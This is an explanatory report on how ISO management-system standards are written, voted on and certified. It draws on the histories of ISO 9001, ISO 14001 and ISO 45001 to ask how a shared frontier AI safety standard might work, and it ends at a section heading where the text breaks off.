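# International management-system standards for frontier AI safety

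## What a management-system standard is and how ISO adopts one

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation directs, checks and improves its own work, not for the products it makes. To meet ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, a factory must know what its customers need, check its output and fix the causes of its mistakes, whether it makes surgical needles or garden chairs. An outside auditor can then certify that the factory meets the standard.

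Most of the well-known standards of this kind come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, sometimes together with IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. The members of both are national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom, and are often not part of the government. *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2023), a report by Eastern Research Group for the US Department of Labor, describes ANSI as a private, nonprofit organisation. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, handles standards for artificial intelligence and already has a general management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. A shared frontier standard would be narrower, setting international requirements for how developers manage the risks of the most capable systems.

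Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop behind the frontier when someone releases a better one. This makes it harder to write requirements for a particular model than for the company that builds it.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Such a policy is usually based on risk thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

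### Products, tests and management systems

Some technical standards let buyers know what they are getting, as with battery sizes, and others make components fit together. Eastern Research Group put management-system standards in a separate group, meant to assure people that an organisation manages its processes so as to control risk. For AI, it also helps to treat test methods separately. The drafting guide ISO/IEC 17007, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in February, similarly separates requirements for the thing being assessed, methods such as tests, and rules for the whole assessment scheme.

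The following invented examples, one for each kind of standard, concern the same frontier AI danger. A product standard, which you check by examining the model, might require a released model to refuse 99% of the requests in a fixed set of questions about biological weapons. A test method would specify how to measure that percentage, including how many times to ask each question, whether testers may try to trick the model, and who grades the answers. It need not contain a pass mark. A management-system standard, which you check by examining the company, would require the developer to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, give somebody the authority to hold back a release, and keep records showing that it did both.

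Under the current edition of ISO and IEC's joint rulebook, the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a management-system standard may not contain specifications for the organisation's products, test methods or performance levels (the "setting of limits"). So a management-system standard for frontier AI could not state the capability level at which every developer must stop, but it could require each developer to choose such a level, justify the choice and act on it. This keeps the most contentious numbers out of the negotiation. It also means that two certified developers could have very different thresholds, and any common threshold would have to go in another document.

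### One risk through the harmonised structure

ISO's management-system standards share a clause order and core text, together called the harmonised structure. ISO/IEC's *Annex SL* (2018) called this the High Level Structure, and older writing uses that name. APCER (2023), a certification company, lists the standards for quality, information security, the environment, workplace safety (ISO 45001) and energy among those that use this structure. A committee adds text for its own discipline, but under the 2021 rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) those additions may not contradict the common text or undermine its intent.

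The template can introduce topics that have little to do with a committee's subject. When ISO decided to add climate change to it, APCER reported that the new wording was to go into every ISO management-system standard "as a matter of urgency". Developers following a frontier AI standard based on the template would also have to consider climate change.

The requirements fall under seven headings: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A developer could use this template to run its safety work on, for example, the risk that a model gives a person with no scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.

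Under context, the developer identifies the people and circumstances that affect the problem: governments that expect a warning, customers in drug research who need a model that can answer virology questions, and rival models that already answer them. It also sets the scope of the system. This choice matters a great deal because a developer that covers only the models it sells leaves out the ones its staff use internally. Under leadership, top management adopts a written policy and names someone who can stop a release. Under planning, the developer assesses the risk, records which test result would count as too dangerous, and sets measurable objectives, such as an evaluation by outside biologists before every major release.

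Support covers resources, mostly money, competent people and records. Operation covers the work itself. Staff run the evaluation and find that the model exceeds the threshold the company set. They add filters that block the dangerous answers, test again, and withhold the model until the result falls below the threshold.

In performance evaluation, the company checks whether its measures worked. Staff monitor how often the filters miss, internal auditors compare what the teams did with what the plan required, and top management reviews the results. If the auditors find that the team tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company released, the standards call this a nonconformity. Under improvement, the company has to correct it, find the cause (perhaps the release checklist had no line for the version number), remove the cause and confirm that the fix worked. The company repeats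 the cycle for its next model.

Managers know this loop as plan-do-check-act. The planning clause covers "plan", support and operation cover "do", performance evaluation covers "check", and improvement covers "act", while context and leadership frame the whole. ISO still uses the phrase, describing its draft guidance on climate in environmental management, ISO/FDIS 14002-3, as supporting an approach compatible with the cycle. The loop works best where failures are frequent and small, because the organisation can learn from each one without too much harm. A factory can learn from a bad batch of needles, but an AI developer can't safely learn about biological weapons that way, so nearly all of its checking has to rest on tests, near misses and audits. The quality of the tests therefore matters a great deal, but the standard isn't allowed to specify them.

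### Certification, accreditation and how a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone against them. A company can check itself against a standard (first-party assessment), or a customer (second-party) or an independent body (third-party) can check it. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the people who propose a management-system standard should assess which of these the market needs. Certification is a third-party assessment in which auditors from a certification body read the developer's policies, interview staff and sample the records. In the example above, they would ask for the biology results and the date of the release decision, but they would not normally rerun the evaluation.

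The developer pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a body such as UKAS in the United Kingdom checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. For frontier AI, competence looks harder to ensure than impartiality, because an auditor who can tell whether a release checklist exists may not be able to judge whether a biology evaluation was any good.

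A certificate also applies only to the management system. A developer could follow its own procedures fully, keep a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model if those procedures weren't good enough.

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a customer or government requires it. Firms sometimes impose standards on their suppliers, as Eastern Research Group notes, and governments make some standards mandatory, either for their own purchasing or to protect the public. A bank could require a certificate before buying access to a model, and the developer would then be bound by contract to comply with the standard. Legislators can get a similar effect by referring to a standard in law. In the European Union, a company that meets a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, unrelated to the harmonised structure) is presumed to conform to the legislation in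 question. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach is sufficient.

ISO and IEC recognize that their standards may be used in contracts and regulation. In a questionnaire in their 2021 rules, they asked proposers whether the document would serve as guidance, a contractual specification or a regulatory one, and whether it would add to, duplicate or replace government regulation. A national body voting on a management-system standard therefore has good reason to think of the text as possible future law at home and to fight over its wording.

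### From proposal to publication

ISO (2026) announced in a May circular that a new edition of the Directives governing this process would replace the separate ISO, IEC and joint-committee supplements with a single text from 5 October 2026. ISO told members that the way committees develop management-system standards would not change, although a stricter deadline now applies to every project.

Each national body chooses its role in each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote, while an observer (O-member) may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. All national bodies may vote on the enquiry draft and the final draft, whatever their role in the committee. In joint committees such as SC 42, each country has one vote.

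A proposal for a management-system standard needs an extra approval before it can go to a ballot. The proposer writes a justification, a joint ISO and IEC coordination group evaluates it, and a joint task force decides whether to allow the ballot. The 2021 questionnaire asked proposers to list the bodies known to oppose the idea, so a dispute over a frontier AI standard would probably be visible early.

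The stages then run as follows under the current ISO/IEC Directives.

| Stage | Document | Who acts, and for how long | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee, for up to 24 months | An accepted proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote for 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of P-members voting in favour, and experts from at least four or five of them |
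| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks on each draft | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Both approval tests |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote for 6 weeks | Both approval tests |
| Publication | International Standard | The central offices, within 6 weeks | |

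Four P-members must nominate experts in a committee of 16 or fewer P-members, and five must do so in a larger one. The chair may skip the committee stage if the experts already agree. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication.

By default, the comment and voting periods total only 38 weeks. Committees spend the rest of the time drafting and debating the text. ISO and IEC now cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. A committee therefore has at most about four years to get a text to its final vote, which is fast for standards committees but slow for AI companies.

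Experts in the working groups act in a personal capacity, although national bodies appoint most of them. Eastern Research Group interviewed people who had worked on workplace safety standards and found that evidence often informs the text, but that committee members negotiate the final decisions. Reading any such standard as a summary of the science would therefore be a mistake.

### What consensus means

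ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. Consensus doesn't require unanimity.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the committee's leadership decides whether opposition counts as sustained. This responsibility falls mainly on the chair, who has no vote and must set aside any national position. The leadership first considers whether an important part of the interests concerned maintains the objection. If so, it must try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the leadership can record the objection and carry on, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", though the objectors may appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised committee draft has consensus, approval by two-thirds of the P-members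 voting can be enough.

From the enquiry stage on, national bodies vote, and the count alone decides the result, even if there is sustained opposition.

### The two approval tests

An enquiry draft or a final draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else, are negative.

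Suppose 36 P-members vote and nobody else does. The draft needs at least 24 votes in favour to meet the two-thirds test and no more than nine against to meet the one-quarter test. It passes if the vote is 27 to 9 but fails if it is 26 to 10, despite 72% approval. When only P-members vote, the one-quarter test is therefore the stricter of the two, and a draft needs 75% approval to pass. ISO (2026) gives the same figure in its February list of current projects, stating that an enquiry draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote.

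Votes from national bodies that are not P-members also affect the result. Let P be the number of P-members voting and O the number of other national bodies voting, and suppose the others all vote in favour. If n P-members vote against the draft, it passes only if n is no greater than P/3 and no greater than (P + O)/4. The two limits are equal when O is a third of P. With 36 P-members and 20 other bodies in favour, the one-quarter test would allow 14 negative votes, but 13 are enough to defeat the draft because only 23 of 36 P-members (64%) then approve. Support from outside the committee therefore cannot replace a two-thirds majority of P-members. Outside opposition can still defeat a draft that every P-member supports. If all 36 P-members approve and 13 other countries vote against, the negative share is 13 of 49, or 27%, and the draft fails.

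Abstentions are not counted. If four of the 36 P-members abstain, 32 votes remain and nine negative votes are enough to block the draft. ISO and IEC encourage a national body to abstain when it has no consensus at home, so a country whose companies and regulators disagree about AI may well abstain.

ISO also excludes negative votes that come without technical comments. If one of the ten countries that blocked the draft gives no technical reason, nine of 35 votes are negative, which is still more than a quarter. If two give none, eight of 34 are negative and the draft passes. When the committee's leadership and a national body cannot agree on whether a comment is technical, the technical management board takes up the matter. A country with a political objection therefore has to express it as a technical comment, which probably isn't very hard when the text is about managing risk.

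When several committees share a project through a joint working group, only the P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test, according to a briefing from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). The choice of lead committee could therefore matter if SC 42 ever shared a frontier AI standard with, for example, a committee on security.

No single country has a veto under these rules. One negative vote exceeds a quarter of the total only if three or fewer countries vote. In the example, ten countries would have to vote no to block approval, each with a technical comment.

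Starting a project is easier than finishing one, however. The proposal ballot has no one-quarter test, so a new project can begin even if 12 of 36 P-members vote against it. Any ten of those 12 can defeat the draft years later if they still oppose it and no other countries vote.

A failed final draft goes back to the committee, which can revise it, cancel the project or publish a lesser document called a Technical Specification. Publishing a Technical Specification needs the support of only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so ten opponents out of 36 could not stop it. But under the Directives, a management-system standard that sets requirements can be published only as a full International Standard. The Technical Specification could therefore offer only guidance, and auditors need requirements to certify a company.

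## Why these standards arise and how they become international

Companies usually seek certification because someone important to them can't see how they work. An army that buys artillery shells can fire a sample, but this uses up the sample and reveals little about next month's batch. The army would rather know whether the factory checks its steel, trains its staff and investigates its duds, but only the factory has that information.

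During the Cold War, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the US military faced a mass of separate product specifications and began requiring its contractors to have a quality system, so that a review of their procedures could replace some of the detailed product inspection. Inspecting the product is even less adequate for a buyer of frontier AI, who can query a model but can't see which dangerous-capability tests the developer skipped or what its staff do with unreleased models.

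If every customer does its own audits, 20 suppliers with the same 15 customers will undergo 300 of them. If all the customers accept one certificate, 20 audits are enough. But if the customers are spread over five countries and each country recognises only its own standard, the suppliers need 100 audits. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives an example from product testing, where US and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, so carmakers have to run at least two sets of tests. A common standard can remove this duplication, provided that countries also accept one another's certificates.

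This motive looks weaker for frontier AI than it was for manufacturing because there are so few developers. If four governments each assessed five developers, a shared standard could reduce the total from 20 assessments to five. That would save only 15 assessments, although each one could be expensive and would expose company secrets to another set of outsiders.

Firms also support standards to influence how governments regulate them. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, as a club whose members share a reputation. If that reputation is good, a government may decide that regulating the industry is less urgent than other problems. If it does legislate, it may adopt text that the industry helped to write. Büthe and Mattli similarly note that good product standards can make safety regulation leaner or even unnecessary.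 One risk is that firms will write an easy standard and use it to avoid stricter rules. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members on average pollute less and comply better with government regulations, so the standard seems to have done more than protect them from regulation, although the value of the club's reputation varied with the setting.

Governments add to the demand when they require certificates from their own suppliers or cite a standard in law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member states to base rules that affect market access on international standards whenever possible. Büthe and Mattli credit the agreement with speeding up a shift from national to international standards. Countries developed the vast majority of new product standards at home in the mid-1980s, but by 2010 the overwhelming majority were international in substance.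 The agreement covers goods, so it would probably put less pressure on rules for AI developers, who mostly sell a service.

Certifiers also had a financial interest in the spread of management-system standards. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) reported that certification to ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, cost a firm about $187,000 on average in 1996 and took from nine months to more than two years. A certificate typically lasted three years, with regular audits during that time, so a new client meant repeat business. Testing companies, trade groups and accounting firms all entered the market. BSI both wrote standards and certified companies, and it promoted ISO 9000 certification abroad with the British government's support. Certifiers clearly profited, but it is much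 harder to show that the hope of profit created the standards than that certifiers helped spread them.

### From military contracts to ISO 9001

ISO 9001 grew out of a precursor standard, meaning a national or private standard that later serves as the base for an international one. This precursor was British and derived from military standards. The US Department of Defense issued MIL-Q-9858, "Quality Program Requirements", in 1959. The approach reached Europe through NATO, which developed its own series of quality assurance publications. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted these for the British armed forces. According to a short history from the University of Pittsburgh, organisations then began to require quality programmes from their own suppliers, but their requirements differed widely.

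BS 5750 was Britain's response to that muddle. BSI published the first part, *Quality systems*, on 31 October 1979, and it covered design, manufacture and installation. In *Quality Assurance*, a talk to British acoustics engineers, Lukey (1989) said that ISO's experts used BS 5750 as their first working draft, and credited the UK with "a world lead in quality management standards". ISO published the ISO 9000 series in 1987, and BSI withdrew its 1979 text on 29 May of that year. By then Britain had about 6,000 certificates to BS 5750, so its companies and auditors had years of practice with something close to the new standard.

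The University of Plymouth's course notes, *Quality Management and Safety Engineering (BSc)*, describe the 1987 text as focused on checking output afterwards and correcting mistakes, and the 1994 revision as putting more emphasis on preventing them. In 2000 ISO merged the three texts that companies could certify against into today's single ISO 9001.

Law and public purchasing also did much to spread ISO 9000. The European Community adopted it as part of its plan for assessing products and companies in the single market of 1992, and Guler and colleagues report that directives requiring registered quality systems made ISO 9000 an imperative for many businesses. In the mid-1990s, the US Departments of Defense and Energy, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA decided to accept ISO certification from their suppliers. ISO 9000 also replaced MIL-Q-9858, the US military rule from which it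 descended.

By the time ISO published its own standard, buyers had been enforcing the basic idea for 28 years and companies had been using the British text for eight. ISO only had to settle the wording of an existing practice, which is much easier than inventing one. BSI's BS 7799 later became the starting text for information security, and BSI also helped produce OHSAS 18001, a private specification for workplace safety.

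### ISO 14001 and the transatlantic compromise

Environmental management standards developed faster and caused more argument. BSI published BS 7750 in 1992, borrowing the approach of its quality standard. Ireland, France and Spain produced their own standards, and exporters expected to face duplicate audits.

The European Commission was meanwhile preparing an eco-audit scheme. It had first considered making environmental audits compulsory, but the regulation that EU member states adopted in June 1993 made participation voluntary. Companies could join the scheme, known as EMAS, from April 1995. Those that joined had to review their environmental effects at the start, run a management system, and publish an independently verified statement of their environmental performance.

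The push for an international environmental management standard came from the United Nations' Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. ISO and IEC had set up an advisory group on the environment in 1991, partly to prepare for the summit, and business leaders involved in the summit wanted such a standard. ISO created a committee for environmental management in 1993 and published the standard, ISO 14001, in September 1996.

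European and American delegates disagreed about how demanding the text should be. Many Europeans wanted a standard close to BS 7750 and EMAS, so that an ISO certificate would also satisfy the EU scheme. The Americans, many of them from industry, objected to mandatory public reporting and to any requirement that might go beyond companies' legal duties. They worried that regulators and plaintiffs would use published audit findings against firms that had recorded their problems honestly, and that European buyers would use a strict standard to keep American goods out.

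The published text leaned towards the American position. A company had to commit to obeying the law, preventing pollution and improving continually, but it had to make only its environmental policy public. The initial review was only recommended, in an annex. The Europeans kept their stricter requirements in EMAS. In 1997 a European bridging document explained what a company with an ISO 14001 certificate had to add to join EMAS, and in 2001 the EU rebuilt EMAS around the ISO text.

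The committee reached agreement in about three years by making the common text less demanding and leaving stricter requirements to a regional scheme. People who wanted strong environmental rules had reason to be disappointed. But the alternative may well have been no common text at all, and the EU lost nothing by agreeing to this one. A shared frontier AI standard could work the same way, with governments adding their own reporting duties or risk thresholds.

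### How ISO 9000 certificates spread between countries

Organizations don't necessarily use a standard once it is published. Guler and colleagues studied the use of ISO 9000 through annual counts of certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. The world total rose from 46,571 in September 1993 to 271,847 in December 1998. Over that period, Britain's share fell from 60% to 22%, and the number of certificates in China rose from 35 to 8,245.

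They wanted to know whether pressure from powerful organisations, technical knowledge or imitation explained the pattern. They measured pressure by government consumption and the stock of inward foreign investment, both as a share of GDP, reasoning that governments and multinationals are large buyers who can impose conditions. They measured knowledge by the number of articles on quality, engineering, manufacturing and operations per head of population.

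They also built two measures from trade data. The first measures direct ties by multiplying each trading partner's certificates in the previous year by the square of its share in the country's trade, then adding up the results. Squaring gives much more weight to concentrated trade. On the 1993 figures, Britain's 28,096 certificates would add 7,024 to the score of a country that did half its trade with Britain, but only 281 for a country that did a tenth. The second measures competition by giving more weight to certificates in countries that import and export the same kinds of goods, whether or not the two countries trade with each other.

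The regression controlled for labour force, income, EU membership, outward investment, earlier certificates, the year and fixed differences between countries. Since the main variables are logarithms, the coefficients can be read roughly as percentages.

| Explanatory variable | Coefficient (standard error) | Certificates with a 10% rise in the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Government consumption | 0.463 (0.200) | 4.5% more |
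| Inward foreign investment | 0.369 (0.070) | 3.6% more |
| Trade ties with certified countries | 0.722 (0.067) | 7.1% more |
| Similar trade profile to certified countries | 0.146 (0.060) | 1.4% more |
| Technical articles per head | 0.017 (0.014) | No clear change |

Buyers and trading partners therefore mattered, but the authors found no reliable effect of technical knowledge. Corbett's later survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006), supports the same mechanism. Its results are consistent with ISO 9000 certification spreading partly through supply chains, from customers to the firms that export to them.

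Some of the results changed in robustness checks. The effects of government consumption and similar trade profiles lost statistical significance when Guler and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which they considered unsuitable for these data. Technical knowledge became significant in two other checks. Government consumption is also a crude measure of purchasing pressure because it includes teachers' salaries. The data begin six years after the first certificates, so they can't explain why the earliest firms joined. Guler and colleagues also counted certificates rather than changes in practice, and they acknowledge that some firms may adopt a standard symbolically and keep working as before.

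The finding that powerful buyers push suppliers to get certified fits frontier AI poorly. A small parts maker gets certified because a carmaker insists, but most customers of a leading AI developer need the developer more than it needs them, and they have few other suppliers. Governments are the most likely exception, since they buy on a large scale and make the rules.

### Coordination problems and externality problems

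*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) distinguishes two problems that standards might solve. One is a Prisoners' Dilemma. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves money but harms people downstream (an externality). Each factory does better by dumping, whatever the others do, so they all dump, even if they would all prefer a clean river. An agreement to stop needs someone to monitor the river and punish violators.

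In a coordination problem, by contrast, people gain from making the same choice as everyone else. Once a country has settled on one kind of plug, nobody profits by secretly making a different one. The hard part is agreeing on a choice, and after that little enforcement is needed.

Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological effects from those created by government policy. A country that weakens its pollution rules to attract factories creates a policy version of the Prisoners' Dilemma. Two countries that recognise different audits have a policy coordination problem. Abbott and Snidal argue that the right mix of private and public governance, and whether it should be national, regional or global, depends on which of these situations applies.

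ISO is well suited to solving coordination problems, because users have their own reasons to follow a shared standard. It can't solve a Prisoners' Dilemma alone, because it has no power to punish anyone. Frontier AI safety involves both problems. Getting one audit to count everywhere is a coordination problem, and solving it would save developers and governments effort. But developers also have an incentive to skip safety work, because one that skips a two-month evaluation can release its model before its rivals, and most of the people a misused model might hurt are not its customers. A common standard gives courts, regulators and large buyers definite requirements they can choose to enforce, but it doesn't remove that incentive itself.

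### Whose text becomes the international one

Even in a pure coordination problem, people care which option is chosen, because a company whose current practice becomes the standard avoids the cost of changing, while its competitors do not.

Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, attributed this advantage to the fit between a country's own standards system and ISO's, which they called institutional complementarity. Many scholars of international relations would instead expect the most powerful states to have the advantage. Another school sees standards committees as groups of engineers looking for the best technical answer, in which case no country should do systematically better than another.

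ISO committees settle the scope of a standard early and the details later, and they don't normally reopen what they have settled. Firms that hear about a project early therefore have more influence over it. Because the committees seek consensus, a country that presents one clear position also has an advantage. In most European countries, a single national body passes news to firms and combines their views into a national position. In the United States, several hundred competing organisations write standards. They treat news about international projects as a benefit for paying members, and nobody has the job of combining their views.

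To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 responses from makers of chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel.

| Response | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards should be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
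| Usually hear of a new standard at the preliminary stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Know of it by the enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national body to act for them | 3.1% | 16.0% |

With exports, the cost of switching and several other factors held constant, a US firm was an estimated 11.5 percentage points more likely than a similar European firm to be rarely or never involved in writing international standards. Firm size made no difference after these controls. US firms also asked the Commerce Department for help slightly less often than European firms asked their governments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American state power decided the outcomes.

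Europe has a procedural advantage too. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, an ISO committee can vote to let CEN, the European standards organisation, lead a project. If both organisations then approve the draft, it becomes an international standard without further technical discussion in ISO. Mattli and Büthe note, though, that ISO keeps the lead in the vast majority of cases.

The survey covered product standards, and Büthe and Mattli explicitly treat the ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 series of management-system standards as different. ISO 14001 fits their theory only partly. Its precursor came from Europe, as their theory would predict, but the Americans removed much of what they disliked despite their fragmented system at home. Early organisation may help a country get its draft considered, but the consensus rules let a determined minority remove parts of it. *The Politics of International Standardization*,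 a more recent dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, found that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process, which seems to allow governments a larger role than Büthe and Mattli did.

### A game with two countries

A small game shows why only some disagreements over wording end in a deal. Country A and Country B each have a preferred text for a new standard, and the numbers show the value of each outcome to each country.

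| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A's text | 3 | 2 |
| Both adopt B's text | 2 | 3 |
| Both adopt a compromise text | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Each keeps its national rule | 1, or 2.5 | 1, or 2.5 |

If national rules are worth only 1 to each country, perhaps because their exporters face many duplicate audits, both countries prefer either country's text to no agreement and disagree only about which to adopt. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and Mattli and Büthe start their analysis from it. Going first is an advantage in this game. If country A's text is already in wide use and country B can only accept or reject it, B accepts, because A's text is worth 2 to B and its own national rules are worth only 1.

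The countries can still waste a lot of time if they leave the compromise aside and choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choice. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each backs its own text two-thirds of the time. They fail to match in five cases out of nine, and each can expect a payoff of about 1.67, which is less than it would get by agreeing to the other's text.

Now suppose the national rules are worth 2.5 to each country, because they suit domestic law and the home market is large. B won't accept A's text, which is worth only 2 to B, and A won't accept B's text for the same reason, so going first no longer helps. Both would sign the compromise, which is worth 2.6 to each, but a single clause that lowers its value to either country by more than 0.1 would end the deal. Neither country can pay the other to accept its preferred text, because that text is worth 5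 in total, the same as the two national rules, which leaves no gain to share.

More generally, both countries accept either text when their national rules are worth less than 2. Between 2 and 2.6 they both accept only the compromise, and above 2.6 they don't both accept any of the three. Whether a country accepts a text depends less on how stubborn its delegates are than on how well it can do alone, which can change. If Guler and colleagues are right about trade, each trading partner that adopts a standard makes staying out more costly, so a country that refuses a text today may accept it a few years later.

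The game leaves out a great deal. Mattli and Büthe say that their own two-by-two versions are too simple to describe real standard-setting, which involves many parties and often many possible strategies. With more countries, ISO can publish A's text over B's objection, and B must then decide whether to use it. A country also isn't a single player, because an AI developer, a regulator and a civil society group within it may each value the same clause differently.

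The game also assumes that all the players know each other's payoffs. David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, looked at why standards take so long to write and asked whether the Battle of the Sexes is really a game about revealing information. A country whose national rule is worth 1 has an incentive to claim that it's worth 2.5, and the others may need years of meetings to learn the true value.

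The table also leaves out cheating. Its payoffs assume that a country that adopts a standard also applies it, which is reasonable for plug shapes but doubtful for safety work that slows down a company's releases. A compromise may also be worth 2.6 to both governments because it requires very little of their developers, and the table includes no payoffs for the people a weak standard would leave at risk.

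## Why the workplace safety standard took so long

ISO agreed on a standard for environmental management in about three years. ISO 45001, the equivalent for workplace safety, took almost 24 years, from the first proposal in May 1994 to publication in March 2018. For the first 19 of those years, ISO's members argued about whether ISO should write such a standard. They approved a project in June 2013, on what Eastern Research Group counts as the fourth proposal, and then spent nearly five years on the text.

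### The employers who stopped the first attempt

Canada made the first proposal for a workplace safety standard at a meeting of ISO's environmental management committee in May 1994, according to *ＯＳＨＭＳをめぐる国際的動向の変遷（ILOと ISOとの関係を中心として）* (2003), a chronology by an executive director of the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association. ISO's technical management board discussed the idea twice and then called a workshop in Geneva in September 1996. People from 46 countries attended, and for the first time ISO divided participants into separate groups for governments, employers, workers and insurers.

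Employers made up most of the participants and did the most to stop the project. *La normalisation internationale et la gestion de la santé au travail (II)* (1996), a report by the European trade unions' technical bureau (BTS), describes their reasoning. They said that workers would benefit most from a standard and that legislation was a better way to protect them. They considered the details of safety management a company's own business and saw no proof that a standard would help trade. They also feared that any ISO text would become the basis for another certification scheme like ISO 9000, a reasonable worry given how much companies were paying for ISO 9000 certificates. The International Chamber of Commerce and the European chemical industry's association also opposed a standard.

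The workers' group was less hostile to a standard than the unions' later campaigns might suggest. Its members complained that quality-management policies left out worker participation and that unions lacked the money to play a real part in ISO committees. But they also thought that clear standards would help companies judge their subcontractors, and that a standard could be a useful start in countries with little safety law. They concluded that there was no apparent need for an international standard yet. If ISO went ahead anyway, they wanted it to involve the International Labour Organization (ILO), a tripartite United Nations agency, meaning that governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards there together.

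Governments couldn't agree on whether a standard would be a trade barrier or a way to cut companies' costs. The insurers reached no common view either, although a Finnish speaker presented accident data and concluded that most accidents come from failures of organisation and procedure. If he was right, that is a good argument for a management-system standard. Of the thirteen national bodies that gave opinions, only those of Australia, Denmark, Ireland and Spain wanted ISO to continue. In January 1997 the board shelved the idea, saying there was no need for a standard yet but that one might arise in future.

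BTS predicted that the debate would return to ISO if national documents on the subject spread and companies began to seek certificates, both of which happened.

### OHSAS 18001 and the vote of 2000

BSI already had its own document, BS 8800, published in 1996. David Smith chaired the BSI committee that drafted it and later the ISO committee that wrote ISO 45001. In *ISO 45001 explained* (Smith, 2018), he recalls that the British intended from the beginning to make BS 8800 international. But BS 8800 was only a guide, so auditors could not certify companies against it.

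After ISO declined to act, a group of certifiers and standards bodies turned the British guide into a specification that auditors could use. They called themselves the OHSAS Project Group and published OHSAS 18001 in 1999. The first edition lists 13 members. In Eastern Research Group's table, nine are certification bodies, including BSI, and three are the national standards bodies of Ireland, South Africa and Malaysia. The remaining member is an Irish safety association. The list includes no unions, employers' federations or government ministries. BSI's for-profit consulting and certification arm ran the secretariat. Eastern Research Group found very little public information on how the group wrote the text.

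BSI then went back to ISO, whose leadership had decided in January 1999 that any new proposal on workplace safety would go straight to a ballot, without another workshop. ISO circulated BSI's proposal on 6 December that year. The ILO had decided only a month earlier to write its own guidelines, and it told ISO that it would not stop. It also complained that the proposal did not mention the ILO's draft and that BSI had named the ILO as a possible partner without asking it first.

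The ILO believed that the 1996 workshop had given it the job. In ILO (2001), the record of a meeting of experts, an ILO executive director explained that the workshop had decided ISO should stop and that the ILO would be a more appropriate body. BTS's report from the time records no such handover, and mentions that the employers' group on the ILO's governing body had opposed any ILO involvement in ISO's work.

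BSI took the opposite view of the ILO. In January 2000 it issued a joint statement with ICSCA, a group of multinational companies. IndustriALL, a global union federation, quotes them as saying that the ILO, "due to its scope and membership", was not an appropriate organisation to publish an international standard in this field. According to the Japanese chronology, they also made a concession to companies that disliked certification by saying that ISO should concentrate, for the foreseeable future, on guidance not meant for certification.

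The concession wasn't enough. Voting closed on 18 April 2000 with 29 in favour, 20 against and three abstentions. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 59%. Britain had the support of the Netherlands, Poland, Singapore, South Africa and many smaller economies. The opponents included the United States, Germany, France, China, Brazil and South Korea.

Several countries had moved away from the idea. Canada, which had started the discussion, voted no. Of the four countries whose national bodies had wanted to continue in 1996, Australia and Denmark voted no, Spain abstained and only Ireland voted yes. Malaysia voted no even though its standards institute had helped to write OHSAS 18001. Japan abstained because an 18-member domestic committee, which included officials, employers and unionists, could not reach a two-thirds majority for any position.

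In a statement published by IndustriALL, the international metalworkers' federation thanked its affiliates for lobbying their governments and national bodies and credited them with much of the result. The unions also had help from employers. After BSI made its proposal, the International Organisation of Employers and the international trade union confederation both restated their support for the ILO's guidelines. The ILO then offered to work with ISO on a text that could not be used for certification, but ISO declined, citing the vote.

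### Guidelines without certificates, and certificates without ISO

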